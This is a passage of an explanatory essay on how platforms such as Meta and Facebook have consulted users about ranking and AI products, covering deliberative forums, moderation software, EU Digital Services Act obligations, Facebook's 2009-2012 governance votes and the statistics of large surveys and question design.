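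Meta asked forum participants about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations if users could control this, and preferred agents that fit their culture or region to standardised ones. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls these views a helpful perspective but names no product that changed because of them. Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined the 2025 forum. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of using them for risky medical or financial tasks without safeguards such as final approval by the user.

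In the wearables forum, Americans and Indians both strongly supported user control over the data devices collect but differed on how much oversight governments and other institutions should have, as *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports.

Since the climate pilots, every subject has been a new or still-developing product. As in the Discord pilot, this gives participants more room to influence the design. But it has also kept them away from the feeds that earn most of Meta's advertising revenue.

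### Software in place of moderators

Stanford's software ran the virtual reality forum's more than 2,000 small-group sessions. Siu says that the forum would otherwise have needed over 500 human moderators, fluent between them in 19 languages. The software keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds and nudges people who haven't spoken. It introduces each proposal with arguments for and against, and helps the group agree on questions for the experts. If it detects abusive language, it alerts a staff member who can step in.

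The software also transcribes every discussion as it happens, so a small team can watch many groups at once and researchers can later study why people changed their minds. Doubling the number of groups would mean finding and training about twice as many human moderators, but with software the main extra cost is recruiting more participants.

Siu also argues that software makes the results more reliable, because human moderators vary in skill and some do badly. She cites an experiment that compared Stanford's software with human moderators working in person and on Zoom. Opinions shifted in similar ways in all three settings, and participants gave similar ratings. Siu's lab helped develop the software, so a comparison by outsiders would be useful.

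An observer from Democracy Technologies, a news site, watched some of the 2023 groups and found the discussions good enough to expect such software to last. But many people didn't realise they could end their turn early, so groups sat in silence until the 45 seconds ran out. Some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated nudges. A human moderator would probably have dealt with the silences quickly, and a better interface could do the same.

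Using software to run the discussions is the cheapest way to involve more people, but it has the less obvious effect of giving more influence to whoever writes the proposals. The software can run thousands of identical discussions partly because every group works through the same fixed list. An assembly that writes its own proposals, like the imagined group that wanted an exception for news, needs someone to merge competing drafts and settle what goes to a vote.

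### Who writes the questions

Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics for the 2023 forum with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies global citizens' assemblies, told the site that sponsors limit what a deliberation can achieve before selecting any experts or participants. In a forum on ranking, Facebook could ask how strongly to demote harmful posts without asking whether comments should raise a post's score. Participants could then deliberate well without considering the most important part of the objective.

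BIT thinks deliberation is most valuable for issues that directly affect users, involve difficult trade-offs and lack a clear consensus inside the company. A ranking objective easily meets the first two conditions and has sometimes met the third, as when Facebook's staff argued for years about reshares. But a company that requires internal disagreement will never consult the public when its executives agree, even if most users would disagree with them.

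Ovadya's answer is to take the agenda away from the sponsor. He suggests that an independent body could identify issues for assemblies, and his example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Assembly members could also call their own experts and rewrite the proposals they are given.

A 2021 Canadian deliberative poll on foreign policy tried something similar. Before the main event, which had 444 participants, local chapters of the Canadian International Council used Stanford's software to discuss the draft materials and agree on what was missing. One of their proposals went into the final version. The result is modest, but it shows that organisers can let others add to the agenda and still keep the fixed list that makes large polls affordable.

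Errors in summarising the results can also change their meaning. In an early account of the climate pilots, BIT wrote that participants wanted Meta to "curb the spread" of problematic content, which is hard to reconcile with their opposition to downranking. Broxmeyer wrote that participants' perspectives in the 2023 forum changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. In Chang and colleagues' report, 20.5 points is the largest gain on a knowledge test, on a question about chatbot hallucinations, while the largest shifts in opinion within a country were about 16 points. Readers can catch this mistake only because Stanford published the full figures.

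### Who accepts the invitation

A lottery can only choose among people who are willing to take part. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people, and about a third said they were interested. Stanford assigned some of them to the control group and invited the other 3,974, of whom 1,545 took part. That is about 9% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 13% if the control group would have accepted at the same rate. YouGov's panels are also made up of people who signed up to answer surveys.

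Chang and colleagues adjusted the results to match each country's population by age, gender and education, and concluded that the findings apply to the general public. But the adjustment can't correct for other differences between the participants and the public. Around 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which seems high less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The event was about chatbots, so it probably attracted people who liked them.

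Before the event, participants and the control group had very similar opinions in Brazil, Spain and the United States. In Germany, they differed on 13 of 36 proposals, mostly by less than one point out of ten. But everyone in the control group had also said they were interested, so this comparison can't show whether participants resembled the two-thirds of people who weren't.

More reassuringly, they also found that people who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious than those who had, but both groups' views tended to shift in the same direction and the gaps between them usually narrowed. If the same is true of people who decline the invitation, a skewed sample would get the size of the public's support wrong more often than its direction. The equivalent check for ranking would be whether heavy and light users of a feed want different things from it.

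Organisers can also make it easier for people to accept an invitation. Meta says it helps participants with childcare, devices and internet access where they need it, and Ovadya reports that some assemblies support people who can't read. He concedes that perfect representation is probably unattainable but thinks assemblies are more representative than many traditional forms of democracy. They also seem more representative than a platform's alternatives, since satisfaction surveys and design workshops also include only people who choose to respond and usually don't reserve places for under-represented groups.

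### Whether everyone else accepts the answer

Even when a sample is perfectly representative, deliberation changes participants' minds while everyone outside the room keeps their original opinion. Before the 2023 forum, the most popular option among American participants, with 34% support, was for a chatbot to remind users that it is a bot every time it responds. After the discussions only 19% wanted this, and more people preferred a notice at registration or an occasional reminder. An American who still wants a reminder with every response might wonder why support for it fell among their representatives.

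BIT expects, based on evidence from outside social media, that users will respect and enforce conclusions other users reached by deliberating. The evidence from Meta's forums comes mainly from participants. In the virtual reality forum, 82% said they would recommend the event to Meta as a way to make decisions, and 79% were confident that the company would take the results seriously. A clear majority in the climate pilots wanted Meta to use similar processes again, provided it acted on what they said. These people had spent days with the evidence and with each other, so their approval is weak evidence of what other users would think. The 2023 observer also found that some participants weren't sure why Meta was consulting them. Stanford could easily ask its control groups, which already fill in the same surveys, whether they accept what the deliberators decided.

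Publicity could help. Ovadya wants organisers to broadcast the expert sessions, so that the public can follow the same evidence as the members, but to keep the small-group discussions private. Organisers could also use the transcripts to publish the arguments that changed members' minds. An American who wants constant reminders might still disagree with the members, but could at least find out what persuaded them.

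Ireland went further and held a referendum on abortion after its assembly made its recommendations. People who distrusted the assembly could still vote against what it proposed. A platform could put an assembly's recommendation to a vote of all its users, although turnout in Facebook's earlier votes suggests that very few would take part.

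## The objection that participation leaves power with the company

Even if turnout were high, the company would decide whether to hold the vote, what to put on the ballot and how long to respect the result. Critics of participation think this control matters more than the quality of any survey, workshop or assembly. They often cite Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of participation on a ladder by how much power they give citizens. She called participation that redistributes no power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) also quotes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit".

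### Participation that benefits the company

Users already help to build recommender systems, because their clicks train the models that rank their feeds. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation as work" and note that companies often get it without paying or asking users. They distinguish it from "participation as consultation", which means short projects such as workshops, and "participation as justice", which means long partnerships that benefit both sides. They doubt that a company can offer participation as justice.

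Sloane and colleagues mainly warn about "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to make its decisions look better. When cities require workshops before approving a building project, for example, the experts may hold them and then ignore what residents say. They also expect companies to consult people less as a product grows. A company may pay for consultation while developing the product, then want to enter new markets without paying again in each one. They argue from examples and collected no data, so they don't establish how often participation goes wrong in these ways.

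Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, give a longer history of co-option, in which powerful organisations use participation for their own ends. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs, which made colonial orders appear to have local consent. Large American companies changed participatory design when they adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s, because they wanted better office products at lower cost rather than stronger unions.

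Co-option can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. More than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. The participation was of a high standard, but Birhane and colleagues point out that companies with more data and computing power could use the results and take most of the profit.

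The volunteers wouldn't necessarily be worse off if that happened, since speakers of those languages might get better translation. Similarly, users who help a platform write a better survey question may enjoy their feeds more, even if the company gains more than they do. The complaint is more serious when participants wanted something else and had no way to get it.

### What participants get to decide

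Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, measured how much influence participants usually have. They reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the authors.

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
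| Participants had input into the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could reject AI as a solution | 0 |

Most projects therefore let people comment on a system's appearance or explanations, and at most a tenth let them influence what it optimises for. The zero in the last row is less informative because Delgado and colleagues looked only at AI projects, so their sample would probably not have included a community that had turned AI down. According to *Participatory AI* (2025), another review from 2023 applied Arnstein's ladder and also found that most projects inform or consult people.

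The interviews suggest that lack of goodwill isn't the main cause. One interviewee, who worked on social and crowdsourcing platforms, said that targets "come from the top of the organization" and that they had to fight management to get participants' interests onto the list. Another was "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted. Some defended limited participation, and one said that two hours with people was better than nothing. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) report similar views from 12 interviews about commercial AI labs. Their interviewees thought participation was worthwhile, but it was expensive, scattered across teams and unrewarded, and it gave participants no power to decide anything.

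Participation also has less influence when it starts late. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper about city governments, observes that participation tends to feel like a token gesture if it begins after officials have settled the objectives and the data. It recommends involving residents when a city commissions or buys a system. On a platform, the equivalent moment is when managers set a team's targets, well before anyone drafts a survey question or invites people to a workshop.

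### Options that aren't on the list

Involving people early may still achieve little if they can only choose between options that somebody else wrote. Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied this problem in San Francisco's public schools in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* In 2011, the school district began asking families to rank any of its schools, including 72 elementary schools. An algorithm then assigned places, following these rankings as far as capacity allowed. The district hoped this would give all children access to good schools and make classrooms more diverse.

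The system made segregation worse. Researching the schools took a lot of time, and white, well-off parents tended to learn from one another which few schools were "best". Families without a car couldn't easily get to a school across the city, because there were few bus routes. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would still have been heavily segregated by race and income.

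The district's African American Parent Advisory Council instead asked for high-quality programmes in low-income neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to get a good education. Families can't express this by ranking existing schools. If a family reluctantly put a distant school first and got a place there, the algorithm would count this as a complete success.

Robertson and Salehi still see some use for rankings, because they think collecting preferences can build trust among people with roughly equal power. They cite the food charity's algorithm as an example. For schools, they suggest letting families weigh factors such as distance, comment on the algorithm's priority rules and deliberate together about what the system is for.

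A good new school takes years and a lot of money, while a platform can often add another way of ranking posts quite cheaply. An option missing from a platform's survey is therefore more likely to be one the company doesn't want to offer. A user who would prefer to pay a subscription and see no advertisements, or to have no personalised ranking of news, can't say so by rating a video from one to five stars.

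### A system meant for everyone

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that participation can achieve only so much in a system built for universal use. They write about foundation models, large general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4 that other developers adapt to particular tasks. They reviewed attempts to give the public a say in these models and concluded that nearly all the attempts fell below a "participatory ceiling".

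Participation can leave power with the company, partly because companies exist mainly to protect their shareholders' interests, and working with advocacy groups can expose them to criticism and regulation. The company also controls how it uses people's contributions. For example, the AI company Anthropic asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a chatbot, then kept those with broad agreement and dropped the more controversial ones.

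The other cause would remain even if a charity or a government built the model. People know most about their own surroundings, but a universal system needs rules that apply everywhere. A teacher may have little to say about whether a chatbot should put "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions", but a lot to say about a tutoring tool in their own classroom.

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two layers on top of the general model. A "subfloor" serves one field, such as healthcare, and belongs to organisations like charities, unions or local governments. A "surface" is a particular use of the model. In their medical example, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared transcription model, and check it for known risks. Patients and staff at each clinic then decide whether they want the tool at all. All the examples in the paper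 are hypothetical, though the researchers discussed each one with an expert in the field.

A feed may be easier to divide up than a general-purpose model. It already ranks posts differently for each person, so it could also use different objectives for different communities. The platform could supply the predicted responses, a musicians' union or a city could set standards for feeds in its area, and smaller groups could choose the weights. This resembles the shared feeds on Bluesky, but adds an organisation large enough to bargain. In another example, writers and publishers demand payment through a union for the articles that train AI models, because no single writer has enough leverage.

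Suresh and colleagues admit that a subfloor layer with a very broad remit could become another distant authority, and that nobody has settled who would answer for harm when several organisations share responsibility. They compare the general model's owner to Apple, which can remove an app from its store if the developer breaks its rules. A platform could likewise stop supplying predictions to a community whose objective it disliked.

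### When the community's choice costs money

A platform that sells advertising usually earns less when people visit less. In an invented example, a company is considering four versions of its feed and knows which one each user would like best.

| Version of the feed | Users who like it best | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A: no change | 10% | 0 |
| B: slightly demote divisive posts | 25% | −0.2% |
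| C: strongly demote divisive posts | 45% | −3% |
| D: newest posts first | 20% | −10% |

If the company's executives won't accept a loss of more than 1%, they can avoid having to veto C or D by asking users to choose only between A and B. If people who want C or D prefer B to no change, B wins with 25 + 45 + 20 = 90% of the vote. The company can then truthfully announce that nine in ten users support its new feed, although 65% of all users wanted it to go further.

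Even if C got onto the ballot and won, managers could refuse to launch it, or apply it more weakly than users wanted, as Facebook did with posts that users considered "bad for the world". Another team could later undo its effects while trying to meet a target for time spent. The people who took part would have no formal way to object, and might not find out.

This example supports the sceptics' claim that the company sets the limits, but not the stronger claim that participation changes nothing, since most users get a feed they prefer to the old one. The limits can also be fairly wide, as Facebook's 2017 change to its video recommendations showed. But users cannot widen them unless the company loses something by refusing.

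### Promises made in advance

A public promise makes refusal embarrassing. If the invented company made both of Ovadya's promises, B's 90% would pass the 70% threshold, and the company would have to do something it was already happy to do. If users could instead choose between B and C, C would win with 45 + 20 = 65%, so the company could still refuse but would have to explain why. Such promises are much more useful to participants if they can add options to the ballot.

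Platforms have rarely agreed to be bound by what their users decide. Meta told participants in its largest forum that their recommendations were non-binding. Facebook did once agree to be bound by its users' votes on policy, but only if enough people voted. A company can also withdraw such a promise when its management or finances change, and users would usually have no right to enforce it.

Promises to a regulator are harder to withdraw. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that it has secured commitments from Meta to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The commitments give users better ways to complain about individual posts, but no say in how Facebook or Instagram ranks content.

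### What European law requires

Birhane and colleagues argue that some decisions belong with democratic institutions. Citizens have a right to hold a government to account, whereas people take part in a company's consultation by invitation. Ovadya has nearly the opposite concern, that governments would use power over speech to stay in office. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly avoids that danger by regulating how platforms make decisions more than what they decide.

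Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to disclose their ranking parameters, including the most significant criteria and any options users have to change them, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Article 38 requires a feed without profiling. *Recommender systems*, a compliance guide, lists a chronological feed, a random selection and a ranking by overall popularity as examples that would qualify. The company can therefore choose the objective of both the main feed and the alternative.

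The largest platforms must also assess the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to society, and take measures to reduce them. Recital 90, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 90*, says that they should involve representatives of users and of affected groups "where appropriate". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties of their own, and the articles themselves require less. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, platforms must report on their consultations "where applicable", may leave confidential information out of the public version, and must have their own management body approve their plans for dealing with risks. The law therefore encourages consultation but leaves the decision with the company.

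The consultations have been poor so far, according to ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), which examined reports by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025. X had consulted mainly governments and law enforcement. Facebook listed the subjects it had collected feedback on, such as women's safety, but not what people had said or what it had done in response. None of the five gave information about algorithms used for purposes other than moderation, so readers couldn't learn how the companies had assessed their recommenders. ECNL represents the kind of organisation that platforms would consult, so it has an interest in more consultation, but anyone can check the reports for these omissions.

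*Making systemic risk assessments work* is more hopeful about the same process. It argues that the Commission should let civil society refine the standards over time, in what the article calls a "virtuous loop". On this view, the Commission should run the procedure but not define the standards itself, because guarantees of free expression bind it directly. ECNL found that the reports became better organised after the first year but that their content didn't improve meaningfully. Three rounds without much progress suggest that the loop won't start unless regulators apply pressure.

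Regulators have begun to do so, though mostly on subjects other than what a feed rewards. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In July 2026, it fined the shopping platform AliExpress €550 million for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

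Two other cases in 2026 came closer. In July the Commission objected to features of Facebook and Instagram that it considered addictive (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In November it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). The feed treats repeated viewing of videos about weight loss or sadness as interest and recommends more of them. The Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess and reduce the resulting harm to mental health. TikTok disputes this, and the Commission hasn't yet made a final decision.

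The TikTok case challenges the use of engagement as a proxy for what people want, and doubts about that proxy are one of the main reasons to involve communities. ECNL notes that TikTok's risk reports hadn't addressed Amnesty's published research on how the same feed affects children. A company may find outside criticism harder to ignore in an investigation than in a consultation.

Fines under the Digital Services Act could also change the company's calculation. They can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If a fifth of the invented company's revenue came from the EU and it introduced version C only there, it would lose 3% × 0.2 = 0.6% of its worldwide revenue a year. The largest possible fine would be ten times that loss. But the company would risk a fine only if keeping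 its old feed broke the law. The Act requires platforms to reduce certain harms, and a company can do that without adopting the objective its users would choose.

The process can also be slow. In the Meta case over scam advertisements, the Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission did not issue its preliminary finding until December 2026.

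### Changing who owns the platform

Communities can avoid having to persuade a company if they own what it needs. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Birhane and colleagues report that the speakers refused to share the recordings with companies and drew up rules to keep control of them. Under these rules, any technology built from the data must be made by Māori people and benefit them directly.

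Platform users are in a weaker position, because the company already holds the record of their behaviour. Musicians and sellers have more leverage, since a music service needs songs and a shop needs products. They could bargain together over how the recommender treats newcomers, much as Scandinavian unions once bargained over technology at work. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and listeners or shoppers might want something different.

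Members can also own the whole platform. Social.coop, a small server on the social network Mastodon, belongs to its users, who vote on how to run it. It shows that people can govern a social network together, but Mastodon displays posts mainly in chronological order, so members have had few ranking weights to decide. Among publicly funded services, the Dutch broadcaster NPO has gone further by using its audience's ratings in its recommender.

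Suresh and colleagues warn that any central organisation, for-profit or not, can lose touch with the people it serves. San Francisco's school district is a public body with an elected board, yet its algorithm gave families no way to ask for better schools nearby. After widespread complaints, the board voted in 2018 to abandon the system and design a new one. Facebook's users told the company that same year that their feeds had got worse, but they had no vote on who sat on its board.

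## Can a billion users be asked a meaningful question?

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook's users could vote on its rules. Hardly any of them did, and those who voted had to accept or reject long legal documents as a whole. A platform that wants to ask a billion people about its ranking objective faces the same two problems of reaching enough of them and asking something they can answer.

### Facebook's votes on its rules

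In February 2009, Facebook adopted new terms that let it keep using people's information for advertising after they had left. Users and privacy groups protested, and the company responded by opening its governing documents to comments and votes. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos describe the procedure in *A Democracy called Facebook?* Facebook published a draft, and if 7,000 users commented on it, everyone had seven days to vote. The result bound the company only if at least 30% of active users voted. Facebook skipped the comment stage for the first vote, and only two of the eleven later drafts attracted enough comments to trigger a vote.

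| Vote | Active users | Votes | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 200 million | over 600,000 | about 0.3% | 74% for Facebook's draft |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against |

Facebook adopted its own draft every time. In 2009 it said it would ignore the 30% threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). This was easy because most voters had agreed with the company. Facebook also said it would consider a lower threshold for future votes, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports. But the threshold was still 30% in 2012, when Facebook overrode two large majorities because too few people had voted. A binding vote that December would have needed about 318 million people, roughly 475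 times as many as took part.

Low turnout doesn't prove that users were indifferent. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the time of the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice. Some people found Facebook's message in a spam folder after voting had closed. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice-president of communications, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the company had made substantial efforts to inform people by email and in their news feeds. Yet Facebook knew a more effective method from its experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 US elections, which had raised turnout by showing people that their friends had voted. In Facebook's own vote, users had to press a button to tell their friends they had voted. Better publicity could probably have multiplied turnout several times, but it is hard to believe it would have produced 318 million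 votes on a privacy policy.

The ballot would have been a poor guide to users' opinions even with a high turnout. It asked "Which documents should govern the Facebook site?" and offered "Proposed documents" and "Existing documents", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (2012). The December proposal combined new filters for messages, the sharing of data with Instagram and an end to voting. Someone who wanted the filters but also the vote could not say so on the ballot. The 88% may have objected to any part of the package, or to something that wasn't in it, since many commenters wrongly believed that Facebook owned everything they posted.

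*Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012) gives Facebook's reasons for ending the votes. The company had grown to over a billion users and was now a listed company that answered to regulators. It also said the 7,000-comment rule encouraged quantity over quality. Users tended to leave objections of one or two words (Ortutay, 2012, *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*), and the privacy activist Max Schrems had set up a website to help people reach the threshold. The complaint about quality is fair, but Facebook wrote the rule that made the number of comments matter, and it could have dropped that rule while keeping the vote.

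### How many answers are enough

If Facebook had only wanted to know what its users thought, it could have asked about a thousand of them at random. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of people who say yes and *n* is the number of answers. The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level, so that 95 out of 100 random samples will land within the margin of the true share. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split (*p* = 0.5). With 1,067 answers, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,067) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

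The formula for the margin of error doesn't include the size of the population. A correction reduces the margin when the sample includes a large part of the population, but it makes no practical difference for a platform with a billion users. If Facebook had picked the 668,872 people who voted in December 2012 at random, the margin would have been about a tenth of a percentage point. But they chose to take part, so their votes are very weak evidence of what the other billion users thought. A turnout threshold can still be a worthwhile test of whether a vote has enough authority to bind a company, but it is an extremely inefficient way to measure opinion.

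A single national or global figure won't help much if communities want different objectives. A margin of error of 3 percentage points requires 1,067 answers per community, so a platform with 10,000 communities would need about 10.7 million answers. If 2% of people respond, it would have to invite about 530 million people, more than half of its billion users.

Facebook has collected answers on this scale before. Between April 2020 and June 2022, it placed invitations to a university survey about COVID-19 in the feeds of randomly chosen American users. In the first months of 2021, about 250,000 people responded each week. At that rate, collecting 10.7 million answers would have taken about 43 weeks.

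Small communities are harder to survey. At a 2% response rate, a community needs about 53,000 members to produce 1,067 answers, even if the platform invites every member. If a billion users belonged to a million separate communities, the average community would have 1,000 members, and 20 would answer. The margin of error would be about 22 points, so a result of 60% in favour would be consistent with a clear majority against. Statisticians can improve such estimates by using data from similar communities, but this partly assumes that the communities have similar views, which may be least true of a community that wants its own objective.

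### The people who don't answer

The formula also assumes that the people who answer are no different from the people who don't. Suppose half of a platform's users want fewer arguments in their feeds, and 1.5% of them respond to a survey about it, compared with 2.5% of the other users. Even if the platform invites all billion users and gets 20 million answers, only 37.5% of those answers will favour fewer arguments, although the true figure is 50%.

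Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) use an exact formula for this kind of error in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*:

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × standard deviation

The data defect correlation measures how closely a person's opinion is related to whether the survey records it. *N* is the population, *n* is the number of answers, and the standard deviation measures how much opinions vary. In the invented example, the correlation is only about −0.036, but √((1 billion − 20 million) ÷ 20 million) is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the error is −0.036 × 7 × 0.5, or about −12.5 percentage points. A random sample of 16 people would be as accurate on average as these 20 million answers.

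Worse, by May 2021 the COVID-19 survey overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, compared with official counts. For part of that spring, its 250,000 weekly answers were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 answers was about 4 points too high at that time, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of its 11 rounds. Ipsos recruits people by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to those without internet access. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small and medium-sized surveys missed the official figure, so the poll's accuracy seems to come from careful recruitment rather than its small size.

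The COVID-19 survey was meant to describe all American adults, whereas a platform may only want to describe its users. But the survey's respondents weren't typical of Facebook's users either. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) used Facebook's advertising tools to estimate the age and education of its users. People aged 45 and over made up 36% of American users but 67% of respondents, and people who had been to college made up 56% of users but 80% of respondents. Facebook had invited users at random, so these gaps arose mostly because some groups were more willing to answer.

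Weighting can correct for differences in age, sex and education. A platform can also weight by behaviour, since it knows how often non-respondents open the app and what they click on. But it can't weight by the opinion it is trying to measure, so its results can still be wrong. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, and the result was still off by more than 10 percentage points.

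In India, the same Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, and its 25,000 weekly answers were typically about as accurate as a random sample of two people. After weighting, 66% of the sample were men, compared with 52% of Indian adults. About three-quarters had been to college, compared with 13% of adults, but Facebook's Indian users were just as highly educated, so most of that gap came from who uses Facebook. A survey of users could have described their education accurately and still missed nearly everyone else the platform affects.

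Yang and colleagues found that the survey measured changes over time and differences between men and women somewhat better than the overall level of vaccination. A platform might therefore trust a survey's evidence that satisfaction rose after a change more than its estimate that 60% of users are satisfied. It shouldn't trust either too far, because the American surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was increasing.

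Researchers discovered these errors because health authorities had counted the doses. There is no official count of how many people want a different feed, so a similar error in a survey about ranking could go unnoticed for years. The company could run its own check by picking a few thousand users at random, paying them to answer, and following up persistently with those who don't reply. Even at $50 per completed answer, 1,067 answers would cost about $53,000, which is trivial for a large platform. This would be a better use of money than sending another ten million invitations.

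### Four kinds of question

People find it much harder to say what a feed should optimise for than whether they have had a vaccine, which is a fact they are unlikely to forget. The form of the question determines what the company can learn.

The easiest approach is to ask about abstract values, such as how important it is that a feed is fair or safe. A respondent can answer in seconds, and the answers may alert staff to concerns they hadn't considered. But almost nobody is against fairness or safety. Stray and colleagues, who compiled a list of values for recommender systems in 2022, found it difficult to define overlapping and often vague ideas at a useful level, between "do good" and a specific metric. Values also conflict, and a user who gives both free expression and safety five out of five hasn't helped an engineer to rank a lawful post that other people find threatening. Translation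 adds another difficulty. "Fair" could become *fair* or *gerecht* in German, and *gerecht* is closer to "just", so Germans and Britons might give different answers because they had read different questions.

A platform can ask users about trade-offs, such as how many news stories they would give up to see fewer insults. The answers are much closer to what engineers need, because weights are also rates of exchange. The platform first has to find out what the options would do, usually with A/B tests, and then explain this briefly and fairly. People who have never thought about the consequences may make up an opinion on the spot. They may also react differently to losing 10% of news stories than to keeping 90%. Engelmann and colleagues concluded from Facebook's votes that one organisation shouldn't control how voters see the issue, and recommended letting third parties offer competing descriptions.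 A platform could do this in a survey by having its critics write one version of the question and comparing the answers to each version.

Paired choices between posts or whole feeds reveal preferences that people might find hard to put into words, but it takes dozens of answers to model one person, as it did at the food charity. A platform could instead ask thousands of people about a few pairs each and estimate the average weights, although nobody would then see or correct a model of their own views. A choice between two posts can be as hasty as a click, and it can't show whether someone wants variety, which is a property of the whole feed. Comparing whole feeds can show this, but people in the slider experiment often failed to pick out the feed they had designed, so many users may be unable to see the difference they are asked to judge.

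In 2021, Stray and colleagues suggested showing people a summary of what the system had recommended in the past month and how they had used it, then asking them to reflect and rate how well the recommendations had matched their goals. This could reveal regrets that a survey about a single video would miss. If each review took 15 minutes, 10.7 million answers would take about 2.7 million hours of users' time, compared with about 30,000 hours for a ten-second question. Whoever writes the summary also influences the ratings. Someone who learns that they watched 40 hours of cooking videos may say they want fewer because that seems the respectable answer, even if they enjoyed them all. Deliberative polls allow more reflection but take each participant a day or more.

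Social pressure can distort answers to any of these questions, especially if people think the company can see what they say. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* explains that Carnegie Mellon University collected the survey responses and Facebook never received them. Facebook learned only which users had taken part, so that it could calculate the survey weights. The same arrangement would suit a survey about ranking, since some users may not want a company to know that they like watching arguments.

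### A bad question and a better one

Suppose Facebook wants to know whether to demote posts that cause fights in the comments. It could ask:

> Do you agree that Facebook should show more meaningful posts and less harmful content?

Nearly everyone would agree, including people with opposite ideas of what is harmful. The question combines two changes, leaves out the trade-offs and is worded in a way that encourages agreement. Managers could use the result to justify almost any new ranking, even one only slightly different from the current one.

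A better version might be:

> We could change the feed that people in your country get unless they choose another. In a three-month test, the new version showed 30% fewer posts that led to insults in the comments. It also showed 10% fewer news stories. Here is your feed today in both versions. Which should be the standard one?
>
> *The current version / The new version / I have no preference / I can't tell from this information*

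This question describes a decision the company could make. It shows people both a benefit and a drawback, and doesn't force an opinion from people who don't have one. It also makes clear that the choice applies to everyone. In the invented town, a resident might remove council posts from their own feed but want them in the standard feed, so the company should ask about each separately.

The company could also test how much news people would give up. Suppose it tells four random groups of respondents that the new version would show 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% fewer news stories, and support is 70%, 62%, 48% and 31% respectively. Support falls below half as the loss of news nears 20%. Engineers could then look for the strongest demotion that keeps the loss below that level. With 1,067 answers per group, the exercise would need only 4,268 answers in total.

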